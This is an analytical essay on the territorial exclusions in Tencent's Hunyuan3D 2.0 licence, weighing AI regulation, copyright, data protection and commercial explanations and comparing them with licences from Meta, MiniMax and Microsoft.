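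Tencent has also taken a step that applies only to the EU. A contributor called SeanYoungxh added an EU-blocking setting to the download page for 2.0, matching the one on the page for 2.1. Hugging Face's *Gated models* says that the setting identifies EU users by their IP address and works only on models that require users to request access. The page for 2.0 has shown no such requirement, so the setting probably blocks nobody. The choice to block only the EU also reveals little about Tencent's priorities, because Hugging Face's guide describes a ready-made block for the EU but none for the UK or South Korea.

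### Whether the Act covers a 3D generator

Hunyuan3D 2.0 probably isn't a general-purpose AI model, although all of this assumes that it is. The Act's definition requires a model to be capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and Hunyuan3D 2.0 makes textured 3D objects. The Commission's guidelines add an indicative test with two parts. The developer must have used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train the model, and the model must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The shape model doesn't generate any of these.

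The model probably falls short on computation too. Tencent has not published a figure, but a common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token. With 1.1 billion parameters and 3,072 tokens per object, one pass over an object takes about 2 × 10¹³ operations, so Tencent would have had to process about 5 billion objects to reach 10²³ operations. If the dataset was about as large as the one Tencent described for version 2.1, with just over 100,000 objects, that means nearly 50,000 passes through the whole set. The estimate leaves out processing the input pictures, but this is unlikely to close the gap.

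The texture model is a closer case because Tencent built it from Stable Diffusion, which does generate images from text. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Tencent's extra training probably used well under a third.

Tencent didn't have these guidelines in January 2025, so it couldn't have relied on them. It also probably did not write the exclusion for a 3D generator, which would explain why the Act fits the model so poorly. In November 2024 it released Hunyuan-Large, a language model with 389 billion parameters, under a licence that excluded the EU. The Act's rules on general-purpose models were written for systems like that one. Readers in a Hacker News thread at the time suggested the AI Act as the reason, and one listed the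 extra duties for very large models. The acceptable-use policy attached to Hunyuan3D 2.0 also dates from November 2024. It seems likely that Tencent decided on the exclusion for its Hunyuan models in general and reused the text.

### South Korea

The timing of South Korea's AI Basic Act fits this explanation well. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, the day Tencent released Hunyuan3D 2.0. It took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it applies to companies abroad if their activities affect the domestic market or users, and it requires businesses to label generative AI output.

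The law also imposes the duty that the commenter in the September thread mentioned. A foreign AI company with no address or office in South Korea must appoint a representative there if its sales or number of users exceed a set level. The representative's duties include reporting to the government on the company's safety measures. In January 2025 the government had not yet set those levels by decree, but a company of Tencent's size would have expected to exceed them. But the penalty for failing to appoint a representative is mild, at no more than 30 million won (roughly 20,000 dollars).

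Tencent seems to have added South Korea to its exclusions before the country's AI law passed. The Hunyuan-Large licence of early November 2024, as quoted in the Hacker News thread, excluded only the EU. The licence that Arunderan quoted for HunyuanVideo, a video generator, gives a release date of 3 December 2024 and excludes all three places. Tencent could have edited that licence later without changing the date. If it didn't, it added South Korea and the UK within about four weeks, while the Korean bill was still before the National Assembly. A parliamentary committee had approved the bill on 26 November, a week before HunyuanVideo's release, so Tencent's lawyers could have anticipated the law. The law firm White & Case was already describing the bill as a future "consolidated body of law governing AI".

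The AI terms of Tencent Cloud, the company's cloud business, require customers to comply with applicable law and give two examples, the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. They name no British law. These terms cover hosted services and not the downloadable model, so they don't explain the licence, but they do show that Tencent's lawyers regard these two laws as the ones worth naming.

### The United Kingdom

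The UK's exclusion is the hardest of the three to explain by AI regulation, because the country had no general AI statute when Tencent released the model. The government had said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of "the most powerful" AI models, but it had not introduced a bill, and a small 3D generator was unlikely to have been the target.

The commenter who blamed UK chat rules was presumably thinking of the Online Safety Act 2023, which places duties on search engines, sites that publish pornography and services where users can encounter content from other users. On 8 November 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, published an open letter explaining how the Act applies to generative AI and chatbots. Tencent seems to have added the UK to its list in the same four-week period, but this may be a coincidence. Someone who downloads Hunyuan3D 2.0 and generates a 3D model of a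 chair on their own computer is not using an online service, and the commenter admitted being unsure whether the rules cover open models at all.

Tencent may have added the UK to the exclusion because the country used to be in the EU and kept much of EU law after leaving. Companies often treat the two as one region for legal purposes. But this doesn't explain why the Hunyuan-Large licence of November 2024 excluded the EU but not the UK. Tencent seems to have reconsidered within a month, and the public record doesn't show why.

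### Other explanations

Data protection has the advantage of applying in all three places. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, and South Korea has a strict law that the EU formally recognises as offering comparable protection. Two readers of the Hunyuan-Large thread guessed that Tencent had trained on data protected by privacy law. That is plausible for a language model trained on text from the web, but less so for a model trained on the shapes of objects. (The texture model is an exception, since Stable Diffusion learned from pictures on the web, many of which show people.)

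Data protection also explains the borders of the Territory poorly. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are not in the EU, but they have applied the GDPR since 2018. Tencent's licence includes them in the Territory, so studios there may use the model. The EU AI Act did not yet apply in those three countries in January 2025. If Tencent was worried about the GDPR, it should have excluded them along with the EU, but it had no need to if its concern was the AI Act. This is only modest evidence, because Tencent may have overlooked them. Data protection also fails to explain why Tencent did not exclude Japan, whose data-protection law the EU recognises too.

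Copyright better explains the UK's exclusion. British law lets people copy works for data analysis without permission only for non-commercial research, which leaves commercial AI developers exposed to infringement claims. Getty Images, a photo agency, was also suing the maker of Stable Diffusion in London when Tencent released its model. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy of its photographs, and that bringing it into the UK was therefore unlawful. If the court had agreed, distributing Tencent's texture model in the UK would have been risky, because it was built from Stable Diffusion. The High Court rejected the argument in November 2025, but that was ten months after Tencent's release.

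However, the same exclusion appears in the licence for HunyuanVideo, which isn't built from Stable Diffusion, so the Getty case can't be the general reason. Copyright also doesn't explain why Tencent kept the United States in the Territory. American authors, artists and publishers had already filed dozens of lawsuits against AI developers by January 2025, and American courts can award up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. If Tencent had excluded countries because of the risk of copyright suits, it would probably have excluded the United States first.

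CyborgPaloma suggested a commercial motive, asking whether Tencent was "trying to sell API requests". Tencent (2025) announced the global launch of a paid 3D service that November, and people who can't use the free weights are more likely to pay for a hosted version. But a wish to sell the service doesn't explain why Tencent excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea in particular. Tencent would have the same interest in selling to studios in the United States and Japan, which are among the world's largest games markets, yet it lets them use the weights for free.

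The remaining explanation is general legal caution. One commenter in the September thread argued that lawyers dislike vague risks and will advise a client to stay out of a market if they can't limit its liability there. Another noted that Tencent is a large corporation but that the people who release a research model may have little access to its lawyers, so leaving out difficult places is the safe choice. This explanation covers all three places and doesn't require any one law to apply to a 3D generator. It also fits the fact that Tencent seems to have reused its licence from one model to the next. But it would fit almost any list of countries, and it doesn't explain why Tencent was cautious about Britain and not about Canada, Brazil or Australia, unless some particular law or bill drew its lawyers' attention.

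The most plausible explanation is a combination of caution and AI regulation. The EU AI Act probably prompted the original exclusion in November 2024, since it clearly covered Tencent's language model and the licence's ban on exporting Output matches the Act's scope. The approaching Korean law is a reasonable but less certain explanation for South Korea's exclusion. For the UK, the best guess is a mixture of copyright risk, online-safety rules and the habit of grouping Britain with the EU, though none of these is convincing on its own.

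## How Tencent and other developers have drawn territorial limits

Tencent has changed some licence terms between models and kept others, which gives some idea of why it excluded certain territories. The table lists seven of its releases by date.

| Model | Release | Makes | Excluded places | Commercial use | Users above which a company needs permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan3D 1.0 | November 2024 | 3D objects | None named in its legal notice | No | – |
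| Hunyuan-Large | November 2024 | Text | EU | Yes | 100 million |
| HunyuanVideo | 3 December 2024 | Video | EU, UK, South Korea | Yes | 100 million |
| Hunyuan3D 2.0 | 21 January 2025 | 3D objects | EU, UK, South Korea | Yes | 1 million |
| Hunyuan3D 2.1 | 13 June 2025 | 3D objects | EU, UK, South Korea | Yes | 1 million |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 28 September 2025 | Images | EU, UK, South Korea | Yes | 100 million |
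| Hy3 | 6 July 2026 | Text | None | Yes | None |

The entry for Hunyuan3D 1.0 is the least certain. Tencent's legal notice for that model refers to a "non-commercial" licence and mentions no excluded places, but such a notice might not repeat a territorial limit.

From December 2024 until Hy3, the excluded places stayed the same but the user threshold changed. In the licence for Hunyuan3D 2.1, Tencent (2025) kept the threshold of 1 million monthly users that it had set for 2.0. In September, in the licence for its image generator, Tencent (2025) set it at 100 million. The threshold for the 3D models is a hundred times stricter, so Tencent evidently considered how much commercial protection they needed. The threshold also applies to more companies with each version, because each licence counts users in the month before its release. A start-up that was small enough in December 2024 to use 2.0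 freely needs permission for 2.1 if it had passed 1 million users by May 2025.

The territorial wording, by contrast, is identical in the licences for 2.0, 2.1 and Image 3.0. If Tencent had meant the exclusion to protect its 3D business specifically, it would probably have adjusted that wording as well. The exclusion was more likely a company-wide rule.

Tencent also appears to have copied the text without much thought. The Image 3.0 licence defines the licensed model broadly enough to include language, video, audio and 3D models, and it gives the model's name as "Tencent Hunyuan Image 2.1" next to links for 3.0. All three licences come with an acceptable-use policy last modified on 5 November 2024. The repeated exclusions are therefore weak evidence that Tencent reconsidered them each time.

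Tencent does not seem to have relicensed any version of Hunyuan3D. In August 2026 the licence on the 2.0 download page still excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea, although Tencent had revised other parts of it since the release. Tencent's next image generator, Image 3.0, came out two months after the European Commission had published its guidelines on general-purpose models and still excluded the EU, so clearer rules were not enough to make Tencent open it there.

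### Why Hy3 is different

Tencent released Hy3 under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that allows commercial use worldwide. According to TechNode's *Tencent launches Hunyuan Hy3, integrates model across multiple products* (2026), the model has 295 billion parameters. It is a large language model like Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent kept out of the EU in 2024. The EU wrote the AI Act's general-purpose rules for such models, and a 3D generator probably falls outside them. If Tencent had found the Act's duties too heavy, it would have had more reason to exclude the EU from Hy3's licence than from Hunyuan3D 2.0's.

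One possible explanation is that the law had become easier to plan for. By July 2026 the duties on general-purpose models had applied for almost a year, and Apache 2.0, unlike Tencent's community licence, meets the licence condition for the Act's open-source exemption.

Competition may have mattered more. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released its R1 language model on 20 January 2025, the day before Hunyuan3D 2.0, under the MIT licence, which has no territorial limit. A developer in Munich who could not legally use a Tencent language model had good free alternatives. DeepSeek's choice also shows that a Chinese company could accept the risk under the same law, although DeepSeek had less to lose from a fine based on turnover because its revenue was far smaller than Tencent's.

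Hy3 also counts against the theory that Tencent restricts its weights to sell access to its servers. Tencent gives Europeans the Hy3 weights for free while also selling access to the hosted model, for which TechNode reports prices of 1 yuan per million input tokens and 4 yuan per million output tokens. But few people own hardware that can run a model with 295 billion parameters, so most users will pay someone to host it. Hunyuan3D 2.0 runs on a single graphics card, so its free weights compete more directly with a paid service.

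Tencent continued to set territorial limits after Hy3. *韩国网友不满* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 快科技, reported on 1 December 2026 that South Koreans were annoyed that new open models from Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent excluded their country, along with the EU and the UK. 快科技 blames South Korean regulation and denies that the companies are targeting Koreans, but it cites no statement from any of them, so the article is poor evidence of Tencent's reasons. It is reasonable evidence that Tencent still uses the exclusion, although it does not name the Tencent model.

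### The hosted 3D service

The 3D service that Tencent launched worldwide in November 2025 appears to be open to customers in the EU, the UK and South Korea. Tencent offered it to "worldwide creators" and named no exceptions. The contract for the 3D API, which Tencent Cloud (2026) last updated in March, excludes customers in Iran, Cuba, North Korea, Syria and three regions of Ukraine. It does not list the EU, the UK or South Korea, and it does not ban taking output there. However, it limits use to an "applicable designated territory" without defining the term, so some doubt remains.

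This phrase is unlikely to be a hidden exclusion, given Tencent's other dealings. Tencent Cloud's general terms include special provisions for consumers in the European Economic Area, Germany and South Korea. In July 2025, six months after the release of Hunyuan3D 2.0, Tencent Cloud was promoting its Hunyuan models to South Korean companies.

A modeller in Berlin can therefore apparently pay Tencent to generate a chair, but has no licence to generate one at home for free. If so, Tencent must think the law allows it to offer 3D generation in Germany, and must see some difference between hosting a model and giving away the weights.

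The API gives Tencent control that it loses once someone has downloaded the weights. Under the API contract, Tencent can withdraw the service from any territory, and it can do so immediately if a new regulation makes the service difficult to offer there. It can also review what customers do and add visible or hidden marks to the output to show that AI made it. The API is also more profitable than the free weights because companies pay for it, so this comparison can't show whether Tencent cared about control or revenue.

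Tencent promises to defend API customers against claims that their use of the service infringes a copyright or patent, although it limits its liability to roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Users of the downloadable model must instead indemnify Tencent. Tencent seems willing to accept some copyright risk in Britain for a paying customer, which makes it harder to argue that it withheld the weights there only because it feared British copyright law.

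Tencent's cloud terms are weaker evidence about the 2025 licence than they first appear. Tencent Cloud's *AI Service Terms* (2026), updated in June, name the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act as laws that customers must obey. The previous October, Tencent Cloud's *AI Service Terms* (2025) had referred only to "applicable laws". Tencent's lawyers added the two names in the eight months between the two versions, during which the South Korean law took effect. The addition shows that they had both laws in mind by mid-2026, but it does not show whether they did in January 2025.

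In the 2026 terms, Tencent Cloud also disclaims any role as "provider" under the EU or South Korean law in connection with its customers' own AI products. A Hacker News commenter thought Tencent should have used a similar disclaimer instead of an exclusion. A regulator may reject the disclaimer, but Tencent has accepted that uncertainty for its hosted services, which it can still withdraw.

### Meta's Llama

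Meta withheld some of its models from EU developers before Tencent did. In July 2024 it told the news site Axios that it would release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, but not in the EU, because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that Meta's complaint was about the GDPR and the use of Europeans' data for training, not the AI Act. Meta still planned to release the model in the UK, whose data-protection law is nearly the same, because it saw less uncertainty there. It continued to offer text-only models in the EU.

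Meta's restriction covered the whole Llama 4 family when it was released in April 2025, because every Llama 4 model accepts images. Meta grants no rights in these models to people domiciled in the EU or to companies whose principal place of business is there, except as end users of products that contain a Llama model. Tencent's rule depends on where the model is used, so the two restrictions have different results in practice.

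| Situation | Llama 4 | Hunyuan3D 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A Toronto company uses the model at home and sells the results in Germany | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A developer who lives in Toronto runs the model on a laptop during a trip to Berlin | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A German company's Toronto office runs the model there and sells the results only in Canada | No licence | Apparently allowed |
| A German company runs the model in Berlin | No licence | No licence |

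Meta's rule does little to keep Llama out of the EU market, because any Canadian or American company can sell Germans a product built on Llama 4. It mainly disadvantages European developers. Tencent's rule is meant to keep both the model and everything made with it out of the EU, as a company would want if it hoped to stay outside the AI Act's scope. The contrast supports the view that Tencent's lawyers were thinking about that scope.

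The comparison with Meta is limited because the two companies were in different positions. Meta already had hundreds of millions of users in the EU and could not avoid its regulators. In June 2024 it had paused its plans to train AI on Europeans' posts at the request of the Irish data-protection authority, so its announcement a month later may also have been meant to put pressure on officials. Tencent is unlikely to have had that aim, because it did not publicly state any objection for officials to address.

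The EU-blocking setting on Tencent's download pages may come from Meta's rule. *gated*, a test page by Hugging Face employee CharlieBoyer, combined that setting with the Llama 4 licence and nothing else. If Hugging Face built the setting for Llama, that would explain why the company offers a ready-made block for the EU but none for the UK or South Korea.

### MiniMax's H3

MiniMax, an AI company based in Shanghai, excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea, as Tencent does, and also the United States. On 3 August 2026 it published the weights of H3, a model that generates video clips of up to 15 seconds. The H3 licence defines the four places as "Excluded Territories", as quoted on Hugging Face by Shinku in *People in the United States of America can't use this model*. MiniMax kept the same exclusions for H3-Image, an image generator it released on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *MiniMax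 H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026).

MiniMax's *Q&A About License* attributes the exclusion of the United States to the company's copyright litigation with Hollywood studios. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery accuse MiniMax of training on their films without permission and letting users generate characters from Marvel and Star Wars. 박 (2026) reports in *中 미니맥스, 최신 영상 AI 모델 'H3' 韓·美·EU 사용 제한* that a US court refused to dismiss the case in May 2026. For the EU, the UK and South Korea, MiniMax cites changing regulation of AI-generated video, especially on people's likenesses, copyright and content safety. The company says the limit means "not yet" rather than a permanent exclusion.

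MiniMax also says its API is available everywhere because it can filter content and enforce safeguards on its own servers, which it can't do once developers have the weights. Tencent's contracts imply the same distinction but don't state it.

MiniMax, which faced a serious copyright case in the United States, excluded the country from its licence. Tencent did not, which weakens the copyright explanation for Tencent's licence a little further.

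MiniMax's licence also weakens one argument that the AI Act explains Tencent's exclusions. Tencent's ban on using output in the excluded places looks as if it was written to match the Act's scope. But Atlas Cloud, which sells access to AI models, reads MiniMax's licence as banning output in all four places on its list, including the United States, which has no comparable federal law. MiniMax may have applied one clause to the whole list, or it may have wanted to avoid American lawsuits over infringing videos, which would be a reason for an output ban unrelated to the AI Act.

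MiniMax is more flexible than Tencent towards people in the excluded places. It invites them to apply for a licence and promises one to applicants who commit to suitable safeguards. On its Hugging Face page, someone apparently from the company told a user that anyone who applied would get access automatically. Another user pointed out that the application form requires a company name, which a hobbyist doesn't have. Tencent publishes an email address for licence requests, but mainly for companies above its user threshold, and it does not invite Europeans or South Koreans to write in.

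A commercial motive is easier to see at MiniMax. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026) advertises paid licences for businesses that run H3 on their own hardware and describes them as available globally, so a studio in Seoul that can't use the free licence is a possible customer. However, Comfy sells the same licences in countries that MiniMax doesn't exclude, so MiniMax did not need a territorial limit to create that market.

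MiniMax's reasons can't be assumed to apply to Tencent. MiniMax gave them 18 months after the release of Hunyuan3D 2.0, when the EU and South Korean laws were already in force, and they concerned a video model that can imitate real people, which is a much more sensitive product than a generator of 3D objects. MiniMax may also have copied Tencent's list of places, and a company would rather blame regulation than admit that it wants to sell licences. Still, its claim that video models face more legal uncertainty than text models fits most of what the three developers have done. Meta restricted its multimodal models but left its text models open to the EU, MiniMax released its M1 language model in 2025 under Apache 2.0, and Tencent lifted its limits for Hy3 but not for Hunyuan3D. The exception is Hunyuan-Large, the text model with which Tencent began its exclusions.

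### A 3D generator with no territorial limit

The model most similar to Hunyuan3D 2.0 is Trellis, a 3D generator that Tencent compared it with in its tests. Microsoft released Trellis under the MIT licence in December 2024, a few weeks before Tencent's model came out. Microsoft did not exclude the EU or any other territory, even though it has a much larger business in Europe than Tencent and would face a larger maximum fine.

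Microsoft was in a better position to take the risk, because it already had lawyers and staff in Europe to deal with the AI Act. It also disclosed that it had trained Trellis on about 500,000 objects, drawn mainly from public datasets, so it could easily have met a duty to summarise the training data. Tencent had disclosed nothing comparable for version 2.0. The law was the same for both companies, so the difference must lie in how much risk each was willing to accept or how much it was willing to disclose.
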